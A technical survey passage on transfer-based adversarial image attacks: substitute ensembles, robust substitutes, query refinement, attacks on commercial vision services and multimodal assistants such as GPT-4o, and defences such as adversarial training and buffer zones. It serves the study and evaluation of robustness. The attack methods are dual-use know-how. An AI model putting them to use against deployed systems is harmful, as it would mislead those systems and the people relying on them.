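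The logarithmic rule describes the tested range and must fail before the success rate reaches 100%. Results for small ensembles varied widely with the choice of substitutes. The paper's theory predicts that the loss on the whole population of models approaches its minimum at a rate of about *D*/(2*T*), where *D* is the number of input values and *T* is the number of substitutes. For a 224-by-224 colour image and 64 substitutes, that gives a gap of about 1,176, far above the measured losses, which were roughly between 0 and 10. The theory also assumes that the models are drawn independently, but these were all trained on ImageNet. The evidence for the rule is therefore empirical.

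With simple gradient averaging, MIM succeeded more often as substitutes were added, but its success rose more slowly than that of methods that reduce conflict between the gradients. If 64 gradients are equally long and perpendicular to each other, their average is an eighth as long as each one. MIM's rescaling should offset the shrinkage, but the averaged direction may not suit any substitute well. One method that reduces the conflict, from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), looks for changes to the input that are close to a good solution for every substitute and lie where the losses are flat.

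Running dozens of substitutes at every step takes a lot of computation. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) samples a few from a larger pool at each step and reports better results than an ordinary ensemble on Google's and Baidu's image services.

The 2024 scaling study also attacked commercial models that take both images and text. Its substitutes were 12 CLIP encoders, which are networks trained to match images with captions. The attack made an image's features resemble those of a picture of the target. An attempt counted as a success if the victim's description of the image mentioned the target. The averages below cover five targets.

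| Victim | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.0% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.6% | 77.8% |

The abstract reports a success rate of over 90% for GPT-4o, which holds for cats, ships and birds at the larger budget, but the rate for cars was 52%. A description could count as a success even if it also mentioned the original object. According to the paper, at budgets of 16/255 or more the original image loses its influence and the task turns into image generation, so the higher rates are weak evidence about barely visible changes.

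### Substitutes tuned for transfer

An attacker can also get some of an ensemble's variety from a single network. *Weight averaging* combines the weights from several points in training, which tends to smooth out their individual quirks. A related method, LGV, trains a finished network a little longer at a high learning rate, saves copies along the way and crafts examples on them. The *Bayesian attack*, one of the two strongest in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, treats the weights as a probability distribution and averages gradients over several sets of weights drawn from it.

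*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested LGV at a perturbation budget of only 4/255. With an ordinary WideResNet-101 as the substitute, LGV fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 87.4% of images. Ghost networks, which randomly vary the substitute's skip connections, reached 49.4% with the same architecture. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces an untargeted attack that extends the idea of varying the substitute. It seeks image changes that still work when both the substitute's weights and its internal features vary.

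Another way to tune a substitute is *adversarial training*, or training it on images altered to raise its loss. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that a small amount of it improves targeted transfer. This is probably because the training makes a network rely less on non-robust features, so an attack has to alter more robust ones, which other networks are more likely to use.

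### Should the substitute be robust?

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether more adversarial training also helps. Awad and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained ("robust") versions of the networks in their architecture test. The table gives average victim accuracy.

| Substitutes | Ordinary victims | Robust victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust | 26.6% | 13.2% |

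Robust substitutes transferred better to both kinds of victim. Djilani and colleagues found instead that the substitute should match the victim. Their table appears to report attack success, in which case higher figures mean better transfer. BASES is an ensemble attack that also queries the victim.

| Attack and victim | Ordinary substitutes | Robust substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost networks, undefended ResNet-50 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
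| BASES, undefended ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 17.9% |
| Ghost networks, robust Swin-L | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| BASES, robust Swin-L | 1.3% | 12.6% |

Across all the attacks tested, robust substitutes lowered success against the undefended victim by an average of 35.2 points and raised it against robust victims by about 6.4. Robust victims' gradients also aligned better with those of robust substitutes, even when the architectures differed.

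The studies agree about robust victims and conflict only about ordinary ones. Differences in setup could account for that conflict:

- **Degree of robustness.** Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks against changes of only 2/255. Their DenseNet-121 kept 13.3% accuracy under a white-box attack at 4/255, whereas the Swin-L in *RobustBlack* kept about 60% under a stronger attack. Their substitutes are therefore closer to the slightly robust ones that Springer and colleagues recommend.
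- **Budget.** Awad and colleagues allowed changes of 16/255, four times the *RobustBlack* budget. Altering sturdy features probably takes larger changes, so a small budget puts a robust substitute at a disadvantage.
- **Architecture.** The ordinary substitute did better in only five of the 32 pairings with ordinary victims in *Defense That Attacks*. Three of the five paired networks from the same family, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. In *RobustBlack*, the single substitute and the undefended victim were both ResNets. Robust convolutional substitutes helped most against the ordinary ViT-B, whose accuracy they lowered by a further 14 to 20 points.

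Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. LGV's results suggest that the degree of robustness matters. Against the undefended ResNet-50, LGV did almost as well from a robust substitute as from an ordinary one (81.3% versus 87.4%), and Djilani and colleagues suspect that LGV's extra training weakens the substitute's robustness.

In an earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, substitutes also transferred better to a victim with the same kind of training, ordinary or robust. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019), 63.6% of examples from three ordinary substitutes reached an ordinary victim's least likely class, compared with 18.4% from two robust ones. Against a robust victim, where any error counted as success, the ordinary substitutes' rate was 10.1% and the robust substitutes' rate was 40.7%. None of the 31 possible combinations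 of the five substitutes transferred well to both victims, so mixing ordinary and robust substitutes is not a dependable choice when the victim's training is unknown.

### Refining a transferred example with queries

A failed transfer can still be useful to an attacker who can query the victim. The hybrid attack of Suya and colleagues works as follows:

1. Craft a candidate on an ensemble of substitutes, and submit it to the victim.
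2. If it succeeds, move on to the next image.
3. If it fails, start a query-based search from the candidate instead of from the original image, but keep the result within the original image's budget.

The search needs the victim's class probabilities to estimate the gradient. The table gives the average number of queries per targeted success on undefended victims when the search method is AutoZOOM. The last column excludes candidates that transferred directly, so it measures only the benefit of the better starting point.

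| Dataset | Candidates that transferred directly | Queries, search alone → hybrid | Queries without direct transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.8% | 1,610 → 282 | 3,248 → 770 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 1,203 → 276 | 2,143 → 781 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | 44,354 → 30,089 | 45,166 → 31,174 |

Starting from candidates that had failed to fool the victim still saved many queries, which suggests that these candidates had moved closer to the target class. On ImageNet, the hybrid attack still needed tens of thousands of queries per success. Against the robust CIFAR-10 victim, starting AutoZOOM from the ordinary substitutes' candidates saved less than 4% of its queries, while using robust substitutes raised the saving to 20.5%.

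Suya and colleagues considered two other ways to combine substitutes with queries. They found no evidence that the substitutes' gradients could guide the search, because those gradients were almost perpendicular to the victim's. Retraining the substitutes on labels gathered during the search did not generally help either.

Later attacks reportedly needed far fewer queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) introduced BASES, which uses the victim's responses to adjust the weight of each substitute and then crafts a new example. With 20 substitutes, its targeted success rate on VGG-19 rose from 54% at the first query to 96% after 50.

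*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such refinement caused the gains. It compared eight attacks, including BASES and the hybrid attack, with simpler baselines in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Refining an example with the victim's responses never did better than averaging the substitutes' losses. The refinement methods also did worse than a baseline that queried the victim only to check whether an example worked.

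Repeated attempts can therefore raise the success rate even when the attacker learns nothing from the failures. A success rate after 50 tries is not comparable with the single-attempt rate of an ordinary transfer attack, so a fair test of refinement must also give the baseline 50 tries. The choice of substitutes mattered more than the algorithm. Success fell sharply when Brau and colleagues used substitutes from outside the victim's family.

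These results do not show that queries are useless. *TransferBench* examines attacks that are meant to succeed after a few queries, whereas the savings in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* came from searches limited by default to 4,000 queries per image on the smaller datasets and 10,000 on ImageNet. With that many queries, an attacker can estimate the victim's gradient directly.

### Commercial vision services

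A commercial service differs from a laboratory victim in that the attacker does not know its training data or architecture, it may have thousands of labels, and it usually returns several of them with confidence scores. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, studied four such services, from Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun). They combined different substitutes, training methods and attack algorithms into 180 settings, and altered 200 images in each for two tasks, recognising objects and classifying gender.

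For objects, they matched each service's labels by hand to ten ImageNet classes and ignored labels with low confidence. They counted an error if no remaining label fitted the original class, and a match if any label fitted the wrong class the substitute had chosen. The averages below cover all settings with ResNet substitutes, including weak attacks.

| Service | Error | Match with the substitute's wrong class |
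|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Aliyun's match rate is higher than its error rate because a service can return both the correct class and the wrong one, so a match need not be an error. A classifier that returns one label could not produce this result. The denominator of both rates includes every submitted image, including any that the service would have mislabelled without alteration. Mao and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank the services because the results depend on the chosen classes and confidence thresholds.

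Several conclusions from laboratory studies did not hold:

| Laboratory conclusion | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| Targeted examples almost never transfer | Match rates were low but clearly above zero |
| Simpler substitutes transfer better | ResNet depth made no difference for objects, and VGG-16 did better than both shallower and deeper VGGs |
| VGG networks are the best substitutes | No architecture was consistently best |
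| A larger lead in the logits improves transfer | A larger lead in the probabilities was a better guide |

Making the substitutes more accurate or adversarially training them did not reliably improve transfer. Pretraining on all of ImageNet made them about 5% more accurate and raised the match rate by 2.0 points, but lowered the error rate by 1.8 points. Adversarial training changed the object error rate by about one point and slightly reduced success on gender. The substitutes were trained on small datasets, so these results do not rule out a benefit from the stronger robust networks in later studies.

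FGSM caused more errors than PGD, as some laboratory studies had also found. One reason may be that FGSM makes a larger total change, since it moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, while iterative attacks often move many pixels by less. Across the attacks, the correlation between the error rate and the size of the change was above 0.8 for L2 size but at most 0.41 for L∞ size.

Mao and colleagues tested an attack that used no gradients. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and tried up to 1,000 patterns per image until one fooled the substitute. The resulting images caused errors in 39.1% of attempts on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Aliyun and 16.5% on AWS. These rates were higher than those of many gradient attacks with the same L∞ budget. Much of the untargeted success on these services may therefore come from general damage to the image,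 so a study of a commercial service needs random noise of equal L2 size as a control.

More recent studies mostly use commercial services to demonstrate a new attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tested its own attack and older ones on four Chinese services. The table gives the services' accuracy under each attack, in order of publication.

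| Attack | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 47.0% | 48.5% | 64.3% |
| MIM | 44.8% | 24.7% | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| NI | 40.3% | 26.4% | 26.4% | 49.8% |
| VMI | 35.4% | 22.8% | 23.6% | 47.0% |
| RAP | 22.6% | 20.6% | 18.8% | 47.2% |
| GRA | 25.3% | 17.5% | 14.6% | 34.2% |

The newer attacks generally did better on Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, but MIM, the oldest, beat all four newer ones on Huawei. Accuracy on unaltered images was below 50% on two of the services, so low accuracy under attack there is partly due to errors or mismatched labels already present before the attack.

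Other comparisons are too small to rank attacks. The study of transformer substitutes reports success rates of 74% to 86% for three attacks on Baidu and Aliyun, but it used only 50 images. Each rate has a standard error of five to six percentage points, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

Targeted results vary even more. *Everywhere Attack* (2025), which used 100 images and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the substitute, found Google's service much harder to attack than the laboratory networks. With several substitutes, the S⁴ST attack usually reached its targets on a set of services that included Google's. Both studies counted an attack as successful if the target label appeared anywhere in the returned list, but they used different attacks, substitutes and sets of services, so the gap in their results can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

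## Which defences hold up against transferred examples?

Adversarial training has the strongest evidence. On ImageNet, attacks that change most of an undefended classifier's labels change under 3% of an adversarially trained classifier's labels when the perturbation budget is small. On CIFAR-10, a group of networks that must vote unanimously resisted transfer even better, but it rejected or mislabelled about a quarter of ordinary images. Most other defences tested against the mixed attack helped only a little.

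### Training on adversarial examples

*Adversarial training*, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for network weights θ that keep the loss low even after the worst allowed change:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the defender approximates it with PGD. For each batch of training images, the defender runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. Because the weights change after each batch, the next batch needs a new attack, which makes training several times slower.

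Adversarial training with the one-step FGSM takes less computation than with PGD, but it lets the network lower its training loss without becoming robust. The network can distort its loss surface near each image so that a single gradient step no longer finds a harmful change. FGSM examples made on the network itself then become weak, while examples made on other networks still fool it.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues generated some of the adversarial training examples on other networks, which they had already trained and kept fixed. The network being defended therefore cannot weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients. It also trains on the kind of example that a transfer attacker will send.

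The method did only moderately well against the mixed attack. Mahmood and colleagues built their own CIFAR-10 version from a chain of six networks. The first was trained normally, and each later one was also trained on adversarial examples made on all its predecessors. The sixth was 86% accurate on clean images, and the mixed attack succeeded on 55% of images, compared with 72% for an undefended network. Mahmood and colleagues also tested Mądry's method in 2021. The mixed attack succeeded only 23% of the time, but the pure attack succeeded about twice as often, and accuracy on clean images was only 75%.

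### Thirteen attacks on ImageNet classifiers

Djilani and colleagues tested an undefended ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one against nine transfer attacks and four attacks that query the victim. They then added a tenth transfer attack and tested nine defended models in all, though their abstract counts eight defences. The attacks were untargeted and were run on 5,000 images with a perturbation budget of 4/255. An attack succeeded if it changed the victim's predicted label. All the substitutes had ordinary training.

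The table shows selected results. Swin-L is a large transformer built with adversarial training, extensive pretraining and data augmentation. TREMBA uses substitutes to train a perturbation generator, then queries the victim to search over the generator's inputs. Square uses no substitute. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack.

| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
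|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 57.8% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| DI | 71.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Admix | 77.9% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| BASES (with queries) | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA (with queries) | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Square (queries only) | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.7% |

(The paper also gives 79% as Square's success rate at 16/255, so the first figure in the last row may belong to a different test.)

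The simple form of adversarial training cut LGV's success rate from 90.1% to 1.3%, which left little for the stronger methods to improve. The two defended models differ much more in the white-box setting, where the ResNet-50 has a robust accuracy of about 35% and Swin-L about 60% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

The difference is larger with a larger perturbation budget. At 16/255, the nine transfer attacks changed between 10% and 16% of the adversarially trained ResNet-50's labels and at most 7% of Swin-L's, compared with 71% to nearly 100% of the undefended network's. Running the attacks for five times as many steps raised their success rate against the ResNet-50 by only a few percentage points.

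Attackers who expect a robust victim can do better than the table suggests by using robust substitutes, but even these raised BASES's success against Swin-L to only 12.6%. Weak adversarial training seems to protect much less, judging by how poorly the lightly trained networks of Awad and colleagues did at 16/255.

### Why white-box resistance can mislead

A defence can pass a white-box test and still fail against transferred examples. The test shows only that a particular attack found no harmful change within the perturbation budget, and that attack may have failed because it could not get useful gradients. A classifier that withstood every change within the budget would also withstand transferred examples made under the same budget.

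A defence that causes this failure is said to have *gradient masking*. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before passing the image to an ordinary network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded image unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The network itself is as fragile as before. An attacker can compute gradients on a substitute without the rounding, and any change large enough to survive the rounding may still fool the victim.

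Gradients can also mislead an attacker because the defence adds randomness, or because they shrink or grow out of control over many processing steps. White-box attackers have workarounds for each of these problems, which transfer attackers don't need. One is to replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and another is to average gradients over many random draws.

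The *k-winners-take-all* defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the network's scores jump and its gradients become less useful to an attacker. In the nine-defence study, Mahmood and colleagues found it about as vulnerable to the mixed attack as an undefended network, or slightly more so, in almost every test.

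Adversarially trained models behave more predictably. Djilani and colleagues compared the success rates of 14 black-box attacks with AutoAttack's and found that the two generally fell together, levelling off among the most robust models. One reason may be that AutoAttack includes Square, an attack that uses no gradients, so a model cannot score well through gradient masking alone.

The success of transfer attacks varied more between two groups of models than within either group. Among three models with simple adversarial training, AutoAttack's success fell from 50.5% on the smallest to 42.9% on the largest, but the success of MIM, a transfer attack, stayed between 1.3% and 1.7%. Among four of the strongest models, MIM's success ranged from 0.4% to 0.6%, with no clear relation to size. The two groups differ in architecture, pretraining and data augmentation as well as in white-box robustness,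 so any of these could explain why the second group resists transfer better.

One model, which combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, broke the pattern. It ranked second of the nine under AutoAttack, but at 4/255, MIM succeeded against it more often (2.0%) than against the simple adversarially trained ResNet-50 (1.7%). Djilani and colleagues suggest that its ordinary network shares weaknesses with the attacker's ordinary substitutes. The disadvantage disappeared at larger budgets. At 16/255, MIM succeeded on 6.2% of images against the combined model and 11.2% against the ResNet-50.

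### Training against public models

A defender may not need white-box robustness if attackers can only transfer examples from models they download. *PubDef*, by Sitawarin and colleagues, is a defence for that situation. It extends the idea behind ensemble adversarial training to address which source models a defender should train against.

Sitawarin and colleagues treat the choice of training sources as a game. The attacker picks a public model and an attack algorithm, and the defender picks which sources to train against. The attacker can use a source the defender didn't train against, so the defender needs a varied set. Solving the game exactly would require training a new network for every possible choice, so they instead train against PGD on four models: one ordinary, one adversarially trained under an L∞ budget, one adversarially trained under an L2 budget, and one trained to withstand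 common image corruptions.

In tests using 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms, the PubDef defence kept 62% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model. Its clean accuracy was 78%, two points below an undefended network's.

This defence offers a much better trade-off than ordinary adversarial training, provided that the attacker behaves as expected. It is not meant to stop an attacker who steals the weights or uses queries to search for the decision boundary. It also doesn't cover the mixed attack, in which the attacker trains a private substitute on the target model's outputs.

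### Voting, secret transformations and rejection

Mahmood and colleagues designed their own defence, *buffer zones*, which they renamed *barrier zones* in 2021. It consists of several networks and works as follows:

1. Each network has its own fixed, secret transformation, which changes the pixel values and then resizes the image.
2. Each network labels its transformed version of the image. The defender has trained it on images transformed in the same way.
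3. If all the networks agree, the defence returns their label. Otherwise, it rejects the image as suspicious.

The buffer zone is the region between two classes where the networks disagree. An attacker has to push the image across it, which takes a larger change than crossing a single boundary.

Voting does little if the networks share the same weaknesses. Write *C*<sub>j</sub> for the *j*-th of *m* networks and ψ<sub>j</sub> for its transformation. An untargeted attack succeeds only if there is one wrong label ŷ for which

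$$C_j\big(\psi_j(x+\delta)\big) = \hat y \quad \text{for every } j = 1,\dots,m.$$

Without the transformations, an example that fools one network will often fool the others. Waseda and colleagues found that two fooled networks usually make the same mistake, so the networks may vote unanimously for the wrong label. The transformations are meant to break this agreement, since a single perturbation δ has to fool the networks after every transformation.

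Mahmood and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 in 2019. The table shows clean accuracy, counting rejected images as errors, and the success rate of the best untargeted mixed attack.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Mixed-attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 72% |
| One network with a secret transformation | 90% | 56% |
| VGG-16 and ResNet-56 voting, no transformations | 85% | 37% |
| Two-network buffer zone | 85% | 32% |
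| Four-network buffer zone | 81% | 14% |
| Eight-network buffer zone | 76% | 7% |
| One ordinary network that rejects labels below 99% confidence | 79% | 11% |

With eight networks, the attack rarely succeeds, but clean accuracy falls by 17 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the same design cut the best attack's success rate to 11%, but clean accuracy fell from 94% to 77%.

The secret transformations contributed less than the designers' argument implies, at least with two networks. Voting between two untransformed architectures already cut the attack's success to 37%, and the two-network buffer zone improved on that by only five points. (In the 2021 tests, the gap was about 12 points.) The designers argue that each network receives a different version of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, however, the change to the pixel values consists of adding a fixed random pattern *b* to the image, and

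$$(x+\delta)+b = (x+b)+\delta,$$

so the perturbation itself stays the same. Only the resizing alters it, and one of the networks does not resize at all.

The networks' errors also remain correlated. A single transformed network misclassified 56% of altered images. If eight networks erred independently at that rate, all eight would be wrong on about 1% of the images. The attack succeeded on 7%, even though it also required all eight to output the same wrong label.

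Rejecting uncertain images worked almost as well on CIFAR-10, as the last row shows. It failed on Fashion-MNIST, where the mixed attack succeeded on half of the images at the same 99% threshold. A classifier of greyscale clothing is easier to copy, so the attacker's substitute could probably produce examples that the victim misclassified with high confidence.

All these figures count a rejection as a success for the defender. That suits a system that can pass suspicious images to a person, but it is less suitable for one that has to act immediately, because an attacker may only want to stop it from recognising an object.

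### Later attacks on the barrier zones

Mahmood and colleagues added two boundary searches in 2021, HopSkipJump and RayS. The more successful of the two broke the fixed eight-network defence more than half the time. The table covers CIFAR-10. The success rates can be calculated from the clean accuracy and the combined measure of accuracy under attack that the paper reports.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Mixed attack | Best boundary search |
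|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 74% | 100% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85% | 56% | 100% |
| Random resizing of each image | 71% | 74% | 16% |
| Mądry's adversarial training | 75% | 23% | 48% |
| Eight-network barrier zone | 76% | 7% | 61% |
| Eight networks, six chosen at random per query | 78% | 10% | 13% |

A boundary search compares the victim's outputs for slightly different images. The fixed defence always gives the same output for the same image, so the search can find the edge of the buffer zone and cross it. When the defence picks six of its eight networks at random for each query, the same image can receive different outputs, and the search can no longer track the edge. Randomness alone does not stop transfer, though. Randomly resizing each image defeated most boundary searches but left the mixed attack as successful as it was on an undefended network.

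On CIFAR-10, the barrier zones resisted transfer much better than Mądry's method at about the same clean accuracy. But the evidence comes from three papers with authors in common, and none of them tests an attacker who imitates the defence. The mixed attacker trained one small, ordinary network. Someone who knew the design could train several, each with a randomly drawn transformation, and look for perturbations that fool all of them. The 2019 paper calls this infeasible because there are too many possible transformations, but it leaves open whether a small representative sample would be enough. DI and its successors improve transfer by finding perturbations that survive many random transformations, and if such perturbations also survive the secret ones, an attacker doesn't need to know the exact transformations.

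### Nine defences under the mixed attack

In the nine-defence study, Mahmood and colleagues measured how much each defence improves on an undefended network. They subtracted the undefended network's defence accuracy from the defended network's, using the same base architecture wherever they could. The table gives these gains in percentage points against the untargeted mixed attack with MIM. Figures marked "average" are averaged over attackers with 1% to 100% of the training data, and the others assume an attacker with all of it.

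| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer zones (eight networks) | Unanimous vote after secret transformations | 66.7 | 80.9 |
| The Odds are Odd | Adds noise to copies of the image and rejects it if their scores look abnormal | 31.9 | 2.3 (average) |
| Barrage of Random Transforms | Distorts the image in a random sequence of ways | 12 to 25 | Above 25 at best |
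| Feature distillation | Applies a modified JPEG compression | 13.8 | Below zero |
| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the image with a neural network | About zero | 8.8 (average) |
| Error-correcting codes | Gives each class a codeword that several networks must produce | Below zero | 6.8 (average) |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains networks to differ in the scores they give wrong classes | Slightly below zero | About zero |
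| Distribution classifier | Classifies the spread of outputs over randomly altered copies | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| k-winners-take-all | Keeps only the largest outputs in each layer | About zero or below | About zero |

On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points. Only buffer zones gained more than that on both. The other defence to do so was different on each dataset, which suggests that a result on one small dataset is a poor guide to another. The defences that helped also reduced clean accuracy. The best barrage on Fashion-MNIST, with six distortions, lowered it by 15 points, and using ten on CIFAR-10 left it at about 48%.

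The 25-point mark is arbitrary. The study did not cover adversarial training, which a defender could combine with most of the nine defences. It also left out boundary searches, on the grounds that even slight randomness tends to defeat them.

### How rejection affects the attacker's training

The two defences with the largest gains on CIFAR-10 both reject suspicious images. Mahmood and colleagues point out that this deprives a mixed attacker of training labels, because a rejected image comes back without a class. The defences probably reject images between classes most often, and the labels for those images would have been the most informative.

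This helps explain why an attacker gains nothing by querying a buffer-zone defence. But it cannot be the main reason the defence works, because a pure attacker never queries the victim for labels and did about as badly in the 2019 tests. Rejection helps mainly because an altered image that confuses only some of the networks no longer counts as a success.

### Cleaning the image first

*Purification* defences try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches an ordinary classifier. One of them, ComDefend, achieves small gains typical of the simpler methods in the nine-defence study. DiffPure, a more powerful purification defence, adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and restore a natural-looking picture.

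DiffPure did very well in white-box tests, but the 2025 benchmark *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* found it vulnerable to transfer attacks. Gradient masking may partly explain the difference, because white-box attackers have to compute gradients through random noise and a long series of denoising steps, while transfer attackers don't need gradients from the purifier. The amount of noise also has to balance removing the perturbation against preserving the details that identify the object. Transfer attacks that randomly resize or distort the image at every step favour perturbations that survive such changes, and these perturbations may be the hardest for a purifier to remove.

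## How does the mix of attacks change measured robustness?

One undefended CIFAR-10 classifier can score from 38% to about 93%, depending on which attacks a study runs and how it combines the results. The *attack mix* is the set of algorithms and goals in an evaluation and the weight each receives in the final score. Changing the mix can also change which of two models looks more robust.

### Four scores for the same model

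In their 2019 paper, Mahmood and colleagues report separate results for twelve pure black-box attacks (six algorithms, each run untargeted and targeted), so readers can calculate what other ways of summarizing the results would have shown. The table shows such summaries for the undefended ResNet-56 and for the eight-network buffer zone, which rejects any image on which its networks disagree. The first row gives published figures, and the other rows give averages calculated from published figures.

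| Attack mix | Undefended model | Eight-network buffer zone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest untargeted attack (MIM) | 38% | 90% | 52 points |
| Average of six untargeted attacks | 59% | 95% | 36 points |
| Average of all twelve attacks | 76% | 97% | 21 points |
| Average of six targeted attacks | 93% | 99% | 7 points |

The undefended model's score more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, although the model is the same in every row. The gap between the models shrinks because both withstand nearly all of the weak attacks.

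Including C&W and EAD in the mix substantially raises the undefended model's measured robustness. The model withstood 92% of the untargeted examples from each, compared with 38% to 45% for the other four algorithms. Adding the two algorithms to those four raises the average from 43% to 59% for untargeted examples, and from 66% to 76% for targeted and untargeted examples together.

Both algorithms search for the smallest change that makes the substitute model misclassify, so their examples rarely transfer without an extra margin. The paper's attack settings list neither a margin nor a perturbation budget for them. The average therefore combines attacks that use their full budget with attacks that minimize the perturbation. Adding four more algorithms as weak as these two would bring the untargeted average to 72%.

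Including near-duplicate attacks also distorts an average. BIM and PGD both left the undefended model with 45% accuracy, and C&W and EAD both left it with 92%. Counting each pair as one attack lowers the average accuracy under untargeted attacks from 59% to 55%. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) left PGD out of their comparison because it usually performs much like BIM.

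### The targeted share

Let *q* be the targeted share, the fraction of attempts that aim at a particular class. If a study pools all its attempts with one algorithm, the accuracy it reports is

$$A(q) = q\,A_{\text{targeted}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{untargeted}}$$

With MIM, the undefended CIFAR-10 model has an untargeted accuracy of 38% and a targeted accuracy of 85%, so

$$A(q) = 0.38 + 0.47\,q$$

Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of targeted attempts adds 4.7 points to the score. For the same model, algorithm and budget, a study with 20% targeted attempts would report 47%, and one with 80% would report 76%.

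The mix of attacks changes measured robustness most when untargeted examples transfer well and targeted ones do not. The eight-network defence already withstands 90% of untargeted attempts, so it gains only nine points as the targeted share *q* rises from 0 to 1, far fewer than the undefended model gains.

The formula works only if both accuracies refer to the same set of images. Mahmood and colleagues use the same set for both, but Dong and colleagues divide untargeted successes by the number of correctly classified images and targeted successes by the total number of images, so their two rates need converting first.

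### Clean accuracy and the delta metric

Defence accuracy leaves out the images that a model gets wrong before any attack, and so hides part of the cost of a defence. Mahmood and colleagues proposed the *delta metric* to include that cost:

$$\delta = p - p_d(1-\alpha)$$

The clean accuracy of the undefended model is *p*, that of the defended model is *p*<sub>d</sub>, and α is the success rate of the attack that works best against the model in question. The product *p*<sub>d</sub>(1 − α) estimates the share of all images that the model handles correctly under attack, with the rejection of an altered image counted as correct. Delta is the drop from *p* to that share, so lower is better. For pure untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the two models have

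$$\delta_{\text{undefended}} = 0.93 - 0.93\times 0.38 = 0.58$$

$$\delta_{\text{eight networks}} = 0.93 - 0.76\times 0.90 = 0.25$$

Since *p* is the same for every model on a dataset, delta ranks models in the same order as *p*<sub>d</sub>(1 − α), which is 35% for the undefended model and 68% for the defended one. That product is easier to interpret, and a study could just report it.

Leaving out clean errors can make a robustness figure look much better. The abstract of *Besting the Black-Box* reports more than 85% "robust accuracy" for its defence, meaning 1 − α. For the version that chooses six of its eight networks at random for each query, the paper's highest delta on CIFAR-10 is 0.25. Undefended clean accuracy is 0.93, so this version handled about 68% of all images correctly under the most damaging attack.

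Delta can also hide differences between defences. Under the mixed attack in the 2019 paper, three CIFAR-10 defences have deltas of 0.22 or 0.23, but their clean accuracies range from 76% to 81% and the attack's success rate ranges from 7% to 14%. Mahmood and colleagues suggest choosing between such defences by whether clean accuracy or the attack's success rate matters more to the user.

### When no defence looks better

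Weighting by clean accuracy can reverse the ranking if most attempts are targeted. The accuracies under MIM for a targeted share *q*, calculated from the published figures, are

$$\text{undefended: } 0.93\,(0.38+0.47q), \qquad \text{eight networks: } 0.76\,(0.90+0.09q)$$

| Targeted share | Undefended model | Eight-network buffer zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.3% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.2% | 71.8% |
| 0.9 | 74.7% | 74.6% |
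| 1 | 79.1% | 75.2% |

The two lines cross at a targeted share of about 0.90. Above that share, the attacks succeed so rarely that the defence, which lowers clean accuracy by 17 points, causes more errors than it prevents. With 1,000 images, chance could shift the undefended model's measured targeted accuracy by about one point, which would move the crossing to 0.87 or 0.92.

The 2019 paper's own results for the mixed attack show the same reversal. Against untargeted attacks, the undefended model has a delta of 0.66, far worse than the eight-network defence's 0.22. Against targeted attacks, the undefended model does slightly better, with a delta of 0.18 compared with 0.19. Mahmood and colleagues explain that a targeted perturbation must often push an image past other wrong classes, which act much like a buffer zone. They conclude that designers should judge a defence by untargeted attacks.

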